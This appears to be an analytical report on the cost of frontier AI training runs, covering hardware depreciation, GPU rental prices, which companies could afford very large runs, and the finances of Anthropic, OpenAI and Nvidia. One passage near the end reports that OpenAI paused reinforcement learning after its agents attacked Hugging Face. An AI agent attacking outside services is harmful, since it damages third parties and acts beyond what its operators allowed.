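Electricity accounts for about $34 million, or 6%, of Run A's $0.58 billion total. An H100 and its share of the server can draw 1,275 watts. Cottier and colleagues assume that GPU servers use 75% of their maximum power on average, and that cooling and power distribution add 10% at a hyperscaler or 25% elsewhere. The $34 million estimate uses the 25% figure and an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

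For the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, chips made up 44% of this kind of cost on average, other server parts 29%, the network between servers 17% and electricity 9%. The paper's summary gives lower figures (15 to 22% for server parts, 9 to 13% for the network and 2 to 6% for electricity) because they are shares of the total development cost, including staff.

The method is imprecise for any single model. Cottier and colleagues think their estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of three or four for a GPU-trained model, and by a factor of up to five for a TPU-trained one. They could check only two models against reported costs, and both estimates were too low. They estimated $0.8 million to $0.9 million for BLOOM, an open model from 2022, but the project's budget and energy use imply about $1.2 million. They estimated $0.7 million for Meta's OPT-175B, which cost $1.98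 million according to its training logbook. Estimates based on cloud prices were closer for OPT-175B, at $1.5 million, but too high for BLOOM, at $2 million.

The estimate for Run A also depends on which chips it uses. On new GB300s it falls to about $0.37 billion, because each GB300 does the work of 2.5 H100s but costs less than 2.5 times as much.

### The forecast of a billion-dollar run

Cottier and colleagues found that training costs grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimating costs from cloud prices gave almost the same growth, 2.5-fold. Individual models' costs vary widely around the trend. Excluding models trained on TPUs, whose prices are the least certain, raises the growth to about threefold a year.

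The forecast of a billion-dollar run starts from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 and assumes that the cost keeps growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1.1 billion to train by January 2027.

The trend held reasonably well until mid-2025. It implied a cost of about $0.3 billion for July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, and a run the size of Grok 4's cost $0.58 billion on new H100s. The method is imprecise enough that a factor of two is no reason to reject the trend. By the same method, a run would cost $1 billion at about 9e26 FLOP on new H100s, or 1.4e27 FLOP on new GB300s.

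Nobody has published evidence of a run that large. At least one developer has probably done one, since Anthropic alone spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Run A would cost almost $1 billion in rent at late-2026 prices, but the forecast was about lost value and electricity, so this figure doesn't show whether the forecast was right.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected a billion-dollar run much earlier. In an April 2024 interview cited by Cottier and colleagues, he said developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. OpenAI, at least, seems to have spent less. Epoch AI estimates that the final runs of all the models OpenAI released in 2024 cost about $500 million in total.

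### Experiments and staff

Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model, including experiments, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final training run, with a median of 2.2.

The evidence for this range is thin. The smaller versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI described added at least 14% to the compute of the main run, but this leaves out failed attempts and other experiments. For BLOOM, smaller models used about 63% of the total. OPT-175B's developers estimated its full cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. The upper end of 4 is a judgement about how many large experiments a developer might need.

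Staff are the other large expense. Cottier and colleagues estimated how much time each credited contributor spent on a model and multiplied it by typical pay, which had a median of $330,000 a year including shares. Staff made up 29 to 49% of the development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Gemini Ultra had the highest share, but it lists 941 contributors, and the researchers suspect they overestimated the time many of them spent on it.

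Run A's development uses 2.2 times the compute of the final run, which comes to $1.3 billion of hardware value and electricity. If staff make up 29 to 49% of the total cost, the programme costs $1.8 billion to $2.5 billion. Run B uses ten times the chips but doesn't need ten times the researchers. With the same staff as Run A, its programme would cost about $13 billion to $14 billion. If staff costs also rose tenfold, it would cost $18 billion to $25 billion.

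Cottier and colleagues warn against applying their staff shares to future models. OpenAI's accounts also suggest that a company's whole research budget is much larger than the cost of developing one model. OpenAI spent $19 billion on R&D in 2025, of which about $8 billion went to compute, according to Epoch AI. Run A's rent of $0.96 billion is only 12% of that compute budget. The rest of the budget funds research that may lead to later models or to nothing, so how much of it to count toward a particular run is partly an accounting choice.

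### Buying the cluster

At $42,000 per chip, the 162,500 H100s for Run A cost $6.8 billion with their servers and network. Buyers in 2026 would not necessarily pay less, even though the H100 is now an old chip. *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), from the GPU rental company Spheron, found single cards listed at $25,000 to $35,000 in July, before the cost of a server. These are asking prices for small orders, so a large buyer would presumably pay less.

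SpaceX's spending on Colossus 1 is a useful check, because the site had almost exactly enough chips for Run A at the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that about 167,000 H100e were running there and that capital expenditure on Colossus was $6 billion that year. That is $36,000 per chip, somewhat less than the $42,000 above, even though it presumably includes work on the site. xAI may have got a discount for such a large order, or paid some of the bills in 2025.

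Investors usually discuss the cost of new clusters per gigawatt. We can estimate this for Nvidia's GB300 racks from the prices given earlier and SemiAnalysis' figure of about 48,000 chips per 100 megawatts. At that rate, a gigawatt powers about 480,000 chips in about 6,700 racks.

| Part of a one-gigawatt GB300 cluster | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Chips, at $43,200 each | 21 |
| Rest of the racks, at $4 million per rack | 6 |
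| Network between racks, at 23% of the rack price | 6 |
| Total without the building | 33 |

The network figure is the weakest, because Cottier and colleagues derived the 23% from servers with eight chips. A GB300 rack already contains the links between its 72 chips, so connecting the racks may cost less. The total is still well above the $22 billion per gigawatt implied by the 2030 projection in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which extended older hardware price trends.

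Run A needs about 64,000 GB300s, which draw 133 megawatts and cost $4.4 billion by this estimate. Run B needs 1.3 gigawatts and $44 billion, about a third less than with H100s.

These totals, like those of Cottier and colleagues, leave out the building, its cooling and its electrical equipment. Every $10 billion that the building and this equipment add per gigawatt would add $1.3 billion to the cost of the GB300 cluster for Run A and $13 billion to the cost of the one for Run B. The purchase prices above are therefore minimums for an organisation that starts without a data centre.

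### What Anthropic pays SpaceX

Anthropic's lease from SpaceX shows what a frontier developer will pay for a large existing cluster. The price is $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that Colossus 1 had about 300,000 H100e, and later put the figure at 280,000. If the whole payment were for Colossus 1, Anthropic would be paying $5.70 per H100e-hour using the first estimate and $6.10 using the second. Both are upper limits, because the lease also covers chips in Colossus 2.

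How much compute Anthropic gets, and how much of it is in Colossus 2, depends on the price it pays. At $4.50 per H100e-hour, the price Google seems to have agreed with SpaceX, Anthropic would get about 380,000 H100e, including 100,000 in Colossus 2. At the neocloud price of $2.74, it would get 625,000, and more than half would have to be in Colossus 2. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

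A premium would make sense, because Anthropic needed a lot of chips quickly. In the spring, SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the capacity coming online until August or September. Some were paying Amazon $14 an hour to rent single B200s without a long contract. Google's price works out at about $11.50 per GPU-hour, assuming its chips are Blackwells, which is high but within that market's range. Anthropic could also afford it, because its customers were paying several times what their computing cost and wanted more.

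Anthropic could have bought similar hardware for less than a year's rent. Colossus 1 contains about 200,000 Hopper chips and 30,000 Blackwells, which would cost roughly $10 billion new, including servers and networking. Adding Blackwells equivalent to another 100,000 H100s would bring the total to less than $13 billion. But Anthropic would have had to wait for the chips and find a building with enough electricity.

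At $5.70 per H100e-hour, Run A would cost $2 billion and Run B $20 billion. These are reasonable prices for a developer that has to find a cluster immediately in a tight market, but too high for one that signed its contracts in 2025.

### How long do the chips last?

The share of the chips' purchase price that belongs to a 90-day run depends on how long the chips stay useful. Cloud companies assume different lifespans in their accounts. CoreWeave spreads the cost of its GPUs evenly over six years and Nebius over four, according to Bizety's *GPU Depreciation*. The table shows how much of the $6.8 billion cost of Run A's H100s belongs to the run under each assumption.

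| Assumed life of the hardware | Run A ($ billion) | Run B ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Six years | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| Four years | 0.42 | 4.2 |
| Cottier and colleagues' yearly loss, from new | 0.54 | 5.4 |
| Three years | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| Two years | 0.84 | 8.4 |

A company that assumes its chips will last six years when they last only three will report half the true cost of its training runs, and will have to write off the rest later. DSHR's Blog (2025) points out that this could also hurt lenders, because AI companies borrow against their chips. It mentions a rumour that the bank Macquarie assumed chips would last seven years when making such loans.

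The same blog's *Mind The GAAP Again* (2026) compares AI chips with Bitcoin mining machines. Bitcoin miners also spread the cost of their machines evenly over five years, although the machines earned most of their money early on, so the accounts overstated what an older machine was worth. A three-year-old AI chip on a six-year schedule is still valued at half its purchase price in the accounts, but at 38% by Cottier and colleagues' method.

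Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) describes how a working chip can become worthless. As newer chips do more work per watt, the price of that work falls until the old chip earns less than its electricity and cooling cost. Princeton CITP suggests using rental prices to test demand for older chips, since strong demand would let owners charge good rents.

H100 rents were close to their lowest point when Princeton CITP published this in December 2025. By the same test, the chips have done much better since. An H100 rents for $2.74 an hour, about 27 times the cost of its electricity, which is about 10 cents an hour including cooling, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. SemiAnalysis reports that some customers renewed their H100 leases at the rate they agreed two or three years earlier. According to Asianet Newsable, a16z found that rents for every chip it tracked were 9% to 143% higher than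 they would be under an even six-year decline. Even the six-year-old A100 costs more to rent than it did in January.

On this evidence, two or three years looks too short for chips bought in 2023, and the yearly loss that Cottier and colleagues assumed looks too high for the last year. The implications are less clear for chips bought in 2026, during a shortage. If supply catches up with demand, rents could fall as they did between 2023 and 2025. SemiAnalysis will watch whether the many GB300 clusters starting up in 2026 ease the shortage. It also helps arrange GPU rentals, so it has some commercial interest in an active market.

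Posted prices for on-demand rental have risen for newer chips but fallen for the oldest ones. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median for chips released from 2024 onwards rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026. The median for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, while the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. That fall is about 23% a year, not far from the 28% that Cottier and colleagues assume. However, the mix of sellers and chip models changes from month to month, and the groups include some cheaper consumer cards.

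An owner may also replace chips that still make money. A GB200 provides about 75% more computing power per watt than an H100, so a company that can't get more electricity for a site could earn more by replacing its H100s with newer chips.

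## Which organisations could pay for the largest run?

Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX could each pay for Run A with less than 6% of what they spend on chips or computing in a year. Run B would take between a fifth and a little over half of that annual spending. All seven could probably pay for Run B, but fewer have enough chips and could spare them from other work for three months.

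A candidate has to pass three tests.

1. It can find the money. At late-2026 prices, renting the chips costs about $0.96 billion for Run A and $9.6 billion for Run B.
2. It has access to enough chips at once, about 162,500 H100e for Run A and 1.6 million for Run B.
3. It can spare those chips from customers and experiments for 90 days. GPT-4.5 probably took 20% to 50% of OpenAI's fleet, so 50% is a reasonable upper limit. Run A then needs a fleet of at least 325,000 H100e, and Run B needs at least 3.2 million.

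| Organisation | Spending on chips or compute ($ billion a year) | Revenue and other funds | Fleet (million H100e) | Run A, share of spending | Run B, share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 30 | planned in June 2026 to raise $80 billion | 5.0 | 3% | 32% |
| Microsoft | 41 | at least $44.9 billion due from Anthropic by 2033 | about 2.8 | 2% | 24% |
| Amazon | 17, without Trainium | at least $110 billion due from Anthropic by 2036 | about 2.1 | under 6% | under 55% |
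| Meta | 25 | advertising sales above $200 billion a year | 2.3 | 4% | 38% |
| OpenAI | 50 | reported: $35 billion revenue in 2026, over $100 billion in cash | 1.74 | 2% | 19% |
| Anthropic | 40 | $33.2 billion revenue in nine months, about $249 billion in reserves | about 1.7 | 2% | 24% |
| SpaceX | about 20 | at least $75 billion raised in June 2026 | 1.4 | 5% | 48% |

The spending figures for the first four companies come from chip sales. Each is Nvidia's Data Center revenue for fiscal 2026, $193.7 billion, multiplied by Epoch AI's estimate of that company's share. Alphabet's figure also includes about $12.5 billion of TPUs. OpenAI's figure is its planned spending for 2026, and Anthropic's is its third-quarter spending times four. SpaceX's two Colossus sites grew by around 850,000 H100e in the first half of 2026, which would have cost roughly $20 billion at the price of Blackwell racks.

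The fleet figures for Anthropic and SpaceX are from mid-2026, and the others are from the end of 2025. The Microsoft and Amazon figures are rough estimates based on the same shares of Nvidia's sales, plus Trainium2 chips for Amazon, and may be somewhat low.

The first four rows are also out of date, because Nvidia's Data Center revenue rose to $334 billion in the four quarters to October 2026. If each buyer's share of that revenue stayed the same, the percentage of its budget needed for either run is now about two fifths lower than the table shows.

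### Companies that own their chips

Chip sales are enough to show that the largest owners pass the first test. A company that bought $41 billion of Nvidia's products in a year can afford a $9.6 billion training run. Some of these companies are seeking outside money, but they need it for the whole build-out, which costs many times more than one run. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions Google's plan to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Meta was seeking up to $95 billion in October.

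Alphabet was the only one of the four companies that clearly had enough chips for Run B at the end of 2025, when the run would have taken a third of its chips. The world's stock of AI chips roughly doubled over the next nine months. If the four companies' fleets grew at that rate, Run B would now take 16% of Alphabet's chips, 29% of Microsoft's, 35% of Meta's and 39% of Amazon's.

However, much of this capacity is already promised to others. Google DeepMind had about 1.58 million H100e at the end of 2025, so it would have needed its entire share of Google's chips for Run B. Google can't easily give DeepMind the chips that Anthropic rents, because that contract runs until July 2033. Microsoft and Amazon have similar contracts with Anthropic, and Microsoft also supplies OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon have their own models too, but they use far more of their chips to serve other companies.

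Meta would have to take chips from the recommender systems behind its advertising, which would be expensive but wouldn't break a contract.

SpaceX has plenty of money for Run A and possibly for Run B. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the proceeds of SpaceX's June share sale at $75 billion. Hindustan Times gives $86 billion, probably because that figure includes the extra shares that banks may buy after an offering. In October, SpaceX also signed an equipment lease worth about $40 billion.

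SpaceX's chips are harder to free up because it has committed many of them to other companies. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the agreed capacity is available, which SpaceX expects in December 2026. In May they had agreed on $1.25 billion a month. At $4.50 per H100e-hour, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 940,000 H100e. Google rents another 280,000. If SpaceX has 1.8 million H100e in early 2027, about 600,000 would be left for its own laboratory, enough for Run A but not for Run B.

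SpaceX could get most of those chips back. Either side can end the Anthropic agreement on 90 days' notice once its initial periods expire in January and March 2027. If SpaceX ended it, it would lose $9.3 billion of rent every three months, almost exactly the price of renting the chips for Run B.

### Anthropic's income and reserves

Anthropic is the easiest case to examine, because it published its accounts before selling shares in November 2026. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.6 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports annualised sales of $81 billion at the end of October, $10 billion more than a month earlier.

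Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for the nine months is a poor measure of its ability to pay. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* attributes $94 billion of the loss to an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As the company's valuation rose, the notes became more valuable to their holders. Accounting rules treat that increase as a loss for Anthropic, even though no cash left the company.

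Anthropic's operating result is more informative. The company made a profit of $974 million on this measure in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. The business still took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out in the first half, according to the newsletter thezvi, and about $2.6 billion more in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (Tom's Hardware France, 2026).

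Anthropic has also kept most of what investors gave it. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

The November offering nearly doubled that. NTV's *Anthropic'ten ilk halka arzda 1 milyar 127 milyon hisse satışı* (2026) puts the final total at $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to its founders. Most news reports gave lower figures of $81.3 billion and $79.4 billion, based on the pricing statement (Anthropic, 2026), which covered 980 million shares at $83 each, 956 million of them sold by the company. Those figures left out another 147 million shares that the banks had an option to buy. Two days after the pricing statement, Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks had used the option in full. Seven technology companies, most of them Anthropic's suppliers, bought another $26 billion of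 shares in a private placement.

The two sales brought Anthropic $117.6 billion before fees. With the reserves from June, it has about $249 billion, not counting what it has earned and spent since. The rent for Run B is 4% of that total. Anthropic could even buy the hardware for Run B for $44 billion to $68 billion, but it would still need a building and electricity.

A developer must also be able to afford a failed run. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes Anthropic's warning that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed". With reserves of this size, Anthropic could lose the whole cost of Run B and remain solvent.

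### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic has large reserves, but it has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion of this is due within twelve months of 30 September 2026.

The previous version of the filing, from 2 November, gave a total of $895.4 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that about half, $447.5 billion, is due by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Around $213.8 billion is under agreements that can be ended or that depend on conditions not yet met. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts without a fixed price.

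National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) points out that the table of contractual obligations in the same version lists only $320 billion. Most of the difference presumably comes from leases that have not started and agreements signed after September.

Tom's Hardware compiled the largest contracts from the first public filing. The Google figure below is the newer one from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

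| Supplier | Amount ($ billion) | Until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of TPUs) | about 161 | five years per lease | no, except on default |
| Google | about 121 | 2033 | only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceX | up to 120.5 | 2029 | yes, from early 2027, on 90 days' notice |
| Amazon | at least 110 | 2036 | only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | 2033 | only after a serious breach or for late capacity |
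| Nscale | up to 44.6 | 2033 | in a few cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | about 41.3 | 2034 | partly |
| AMD | more than 20 | first chips in 2027 | only after a serious breach by AMD |

These contracts are the reason Anthropic will have chips at all, because in a shortage a cloud company gives its next building to the customer who signed first. The $70.7 billion due in the first year would rent about 4 million H100e for twelve months at $2 an hour, two and a half times as many as Run B needs. (Some of the money may be for chips that arrive later.)

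Reserving capacity early also costs less. In the third quarter Anthropic needed more capacity than it had reserved and spent $5.0 billion on short-term rentals, about half its compute bill for the quarter. It told investors that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts, and named the rentals as a main reason for its operating loss.

The disadvantage is that Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the chips. Suppose its revenue stays at $81 billion a year. Its third-quarter costs, excluding compute and a non-cash charge for donations, were about $5.5 billion, or $22 billion a year. That would leave roughly $59 billion a year for compute. The commitments through 2030 average about $105 billion a year, so Anthropic would have to take about $46 billion a year from its reserves, or nearly $200 billion by the end of 2030.

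On these assumptions, Anthropic's reserves of $249 billion would just about last, but it would have little left for anything else and would still have almost $450 billion to pay after 2030. If its revenue fell by half and its other costs stayed the same, the reserves would run out in 2029.

Anthropic therefore depends on growth, though less immediately than its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described early in 2026. According to Hindustan Times, he said that a company that buys computing years ahead could go bankrupt if it misjudged its growth by a single year. Anthropic has gained most of its present revenue and reserves since then. Falling prices could also hurt Anthropic, because it has agreed to many of its prices until the 2030s, though they would help a company renting chips for one run. In early December a headline in The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental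 rates.

Anthropic can put off some payments because Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of notes towards the rent, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The 9% interest is added to the debt each year, so $42 billion would grow to about $65 billion in five years. Anthropic also has a $15 billion credit line from banks.

### OpenAI's statements and the reports about it

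OpenAI has published much less. Apart from its plan to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, almost everything known about its finances comes from unnamed sources or leaked documents.

The most recent report, from 1 December, is The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It cites people familiar with the company's finances, who say that OpenAI will use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about this, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

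The reported figures are at least consistent with the official one. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) gives expected revenue of $35 billion for 2026. Together, that revenue and the $45 billion cash burn imply that OpenAI would spend about $80 billion, which leaves $30 billion for staff and everything else after $50 billion of computing. In 2025 it spent $34 billion and earned $13 billion, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

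OpenAI can pay for a large run now. Tom's Hardware France reports that OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, ten times the rent for Run B. Its position in a few years is less certain, because the forecast for 2027 assumes that revenue triples to $105 billion. If revenue only doubled and costs stayed as planned, OpenAI would use up $75 billion that year instead of $40 billion.

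OpenAI's longer-term plans also depend on outside money. In February the company told investors that its computing would cost $600 billion, but a July presentation puts the cost at $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The presentation also forecasts that OpenAI will use up $278 billion in cash from 2026 to 2030, far more than it has.

Investors have become more cautious. OpenAI cut its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had reportedly raised only about $15 billion of it. The company has no rating from the main credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. Deutschlandfunk's *Anthropic überflügelt bei Börsengang SpaceX-Erlös* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed its share offering to 2027, partly because of growing doubts about the safety of AI models. OpenAI could still pay for Run B, but these problems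 could limit how many chips it can reserve for later runs.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic could spare

OpenAI and Anthropic should both have enough chips for Run B by the end of 2026. OpenAI plans to spend about three times as much on computing in 2026 as in 2025. If its fleet also triples, it will have about 5.2 million H100e, and Run B would use 31% of them. Anthropic had about 1.7 million H100e in the middle of the year, and Broadcom planned to deliver TPUs equivalent to another 1.4 million. Run B would use about half of that total, or a smaller share if we include the chips Anthropic rents in Colossus 2.

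OpenAI's and Anthropic's research budgets suggest smaller runs. If OpenAI still uses half its compute for R&D, it spends about $25 billion a year on that half. Anthropic used about two thirds of its compute for research, training and internal work in the first half of 2026. At its current rate of spending, that share would be about $26 billion a year. In 2024, final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. The same share would now be about $2.5 billion a year at either company, enough for a single run 2.6 times the size of Run A.

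Run B would take almost 40% of either company's research budget. A developer that expected a much better model might accept that, but it would have to drop many experiments or serve fewer customers. For Run B to take only the usual 10%, a company would need an R&D compute budget of about $96 billion a year. On this evidence, both companies could afford Run B, but they would probably find other uses for the chips more valuable.

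### Chinese developers

The largest Chinese companies are limited by chips rather than money. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about $18 billion a year. That is many times the rent for Run A and about twice the rent for Run B.

Excluding smuggled chips, all Chinese companies together had only about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025. Run A would have used 14% of them. If one company had owned a quarter of the total, Run A would have needed 56% of its fleet, slightly above our limit. A determined developer could still manage the run, especially if it trained at 8 bits or rented more chips abroad.

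Run B would need more chips than all of these companies had combined. Their total fleet grew about 2.2-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, and at the same pace it would reach 2.5 million H100e by the end of 2026. Run B would still need almost two thirds of that fleet, which is split among competitors with separate data centres. Run A would take more than six months at Huawei's Horinger site, which has roughly 77,000 H100e.

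Smaller Chinese developers lack money as well. Denain and Wu estimated that MiniMax spent at most $51 million on training its video model Hailuo 02, and Run A's rent is 19 times that.

### Mistral and public laboratories

Mistral, the best-known European developer, is limited mainly by money. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 in a round led by ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines. Renting the chips for Run A would use up about half of that. Mistral might have to rent them for a full year, though, at about $3.9 billion, which is more than it raised in the round. US export controls don't keep it from renting Nvidia's chips, so with more money it could compete for them.

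Governments have the money but have mostly not bought enough chips in one place. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that companies' share of the computing power in its data rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. JUPITER, Europe's largest public supercomputer, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each comparable to an H100. Run A would occupy the whole machine for around 20 months, but a public laboratory has to divide its machine among many research groups.

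Larger public machines are planned. The European Commission proposed in February 2025 to mobilise €20 billion for "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. In October 2025, the US Department of Energy announced a machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips. A site of that size would have about 250,000 H100e. If nobody else used it, it could finish Run A in two months, but Run B would take more than a year and a half.

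Nvidia's sales suggest that governments could fund more training than they do. The "sovereign AI" projects they promote accounted for 15% of Nvidia's Data Center revenue in 2025, or about $29 billion, enough to buy the hardware for four runs the size of Run A. But those chips are spread across many countries, and private cloud companies run some of the projects. A government can also pay for training by investing in a developer. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, is among the investors OpenAI expects in its current round.

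### Being able to pay and choosing to

OpenAI stopped some of its training in 2026 while it had plenty of money and chips, so its finances alone would not have predicted the pauses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models and would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

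A pause does not save much money either, because most of the chips are already under contract. If R&D makes up half of the $50 billion, OpenAI's R&D compute costs about $1 billion every two weeks. The company could use some of the idle chips to serve customers, but it still has to pay for them.

Anthropic may face a similar choice. It tells investors in its filing that it "may imminently" reach a point, defined in its own safety policy, at which AI dramatically speeds up progress. According to Rijo, this would trigger additional safety requirements. The company's legal form gives it some freedom to hold back. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects.

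Anthropic also faces pressure in the other direction. The blog thezvi reads the filing as a sign that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to improve AI. Anthropic also owes $70.7 billion for computing in the next twelve months, which gives it a strong financial reason to keep its models competitive.

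## Does money from chip sales flow back into training runs?

Some money from chip sales flows back into training runs, mostly through investments and guarantees. Nvidia's net income of $65.3 billion in the quarter ending 25 October 2026 would cover Run A's rent of $0.96 billion about 68 times, or more than 90 times if each chip rented for $2 an hour.

Net income somewhat overstates what Nvidia can spend, because it includes sales that customers have not yet paid for. Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026) puts the quarter's free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and equipment purchases) at $43.8 billion. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks. The remaining $15.7 billion would still cover the $9.6 billion rent for Run B.

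### What Nvidia would need besides money

Nvidia could easily find the chips for Run A. The run needs about 64,000 GB300s, or 4 to 5% of the Blackwell chips that Nvidia probably sold in the October quarter. They would sell for about $2.8 billion but cost Nvidia only around $0.7 billion to make, since its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products) is about 75%. But as long as demand exceeds supply, keeping them would cost Nvidia the full $2.8 billion in lost sales.

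To train a frontier model, Nvidia would also need a building with 133 megawatts of power, researchers who can develop the model, and enough computing for their experiments. It would then have to compete for customers with the companies that buy its chips. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in August that AI laboratories would account for about a quarter of its business the following year, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia has little reason to compete with these customers, because doing so would give them another reason to design their own chips.

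### How the money reaches developers

Nvidia finances companies that buy or rent its chips. Asianet Newsable (2026) reports that Nvidia's holdings in other companies were worth $109.7 billion at the end of its October quarter. That is the value in Nvidia's accounts, which can be well above or below what it paid. Nvidia has also promised to cover some of its partners' bills if they can't pay.

| Nvidia's financial backing in October 2026 | Amount ($ billion) |
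|---|---|
| Shares in publicly traded companies | 44.2 |
| Stakes mainly in private companies | 65.5 |
| Guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus, at most | 105 |
| Credit support for power and systems | 9.5 |
| Guarantees for neoclouds' land, power and buildings | 3.5 |
| Conditional commitments to neoclouds | 32 |

Only the first two rows list assets Nvidia already owns. The others list possible future payments, most of which Nvidia may never have to make.

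Nvidia has backed a record 129 venture deals, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *‘I don’t even need you guys’* (Dina, 2026), but the largest sums go to a few companies. After the October quarter ended, Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of shares in Anthropic's private placement, according to Asianet Newsable. A year earlier, Nvidia (2025) had announced that Anthropic would start with one gigawatt of its systems. At the GB300 prices used earlier, the chips for one gigawatt cost about $21 billion, roughly twice Nvidia's investment.

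Nvidia had planned a similar but larger deal with OpenAI. In September 2025 they signed a letter of intent to install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed them. The chips for 10 gigawatts would cost about $210 billion at the same prices, so the full investment would have covered nearly half the cost of Nvidia's own chips.

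By August 2026 Nvidia had also agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a campus under construction in Ohio, and OpenAI had promised to use only Nvidia equipment there, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Without Nvidia's backing, OpenAI would presumably have to accept much more expensive terms from lenders and landlords. The guarantee costs Nvidia no cash unless OpenAI fails to pay, whereas the 2025 plan would have required Nvidia to pay at each stage.

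Under an agreement announced in October 2025, OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares, roughly a tenth of the company, for a cent each. It earns this right in stages as it installs up to six gigawatts of AMD chips and AMD's share price reaches certain targets. This works like a discount on the chips that AMD's other shareholders pay for. The notes that Broadcom accepts towards Anthropic's TPU rent are also a loan from a chip maker, worth up to about a quarter of the leases' value.

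Chip makers also finance customers by letting them pay later. The investor Tunguz calculates that Nvidia's customers took an average of 60 days to pay in the July quarter, up from 45 the quarter before. At that quarter's sales, the 15 additional days amount to about $16 billion of extra credit, more than Nvidia is investing in Anthropic's placement. Tunguz links the slower payment to Nvidia's growing sales to customers financially weaker than the hyperscalers. Large deliveries near the end of the quarter could also raise the average.

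### Google and Amazon as suppliers and shareholders

Google and Amazon each design chips that Anthropic uses, rent computing power to it and own part of it. Asianet Newsable reports that Google held 13.7% of Anthropic and Amazon 14.7% after the November offering. At the offer price, the stakes were worth about $147 billion and $159 billion, each more than Anthropic's known contracts with either company. When the shares reached $111.50 on their first day, the stakes were worth $198 billion and $214 billion.

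If Anthropic spends an investment from Google on Google's cloud, all the money comes back to Google as revenue. Google then has to pay for the chips, the building and the electricity. As a shareholder, it also loses about 14 cents in the value of its stake for each dollar Anthropic spends this way, unless Anthropic earns the money back with the chips.

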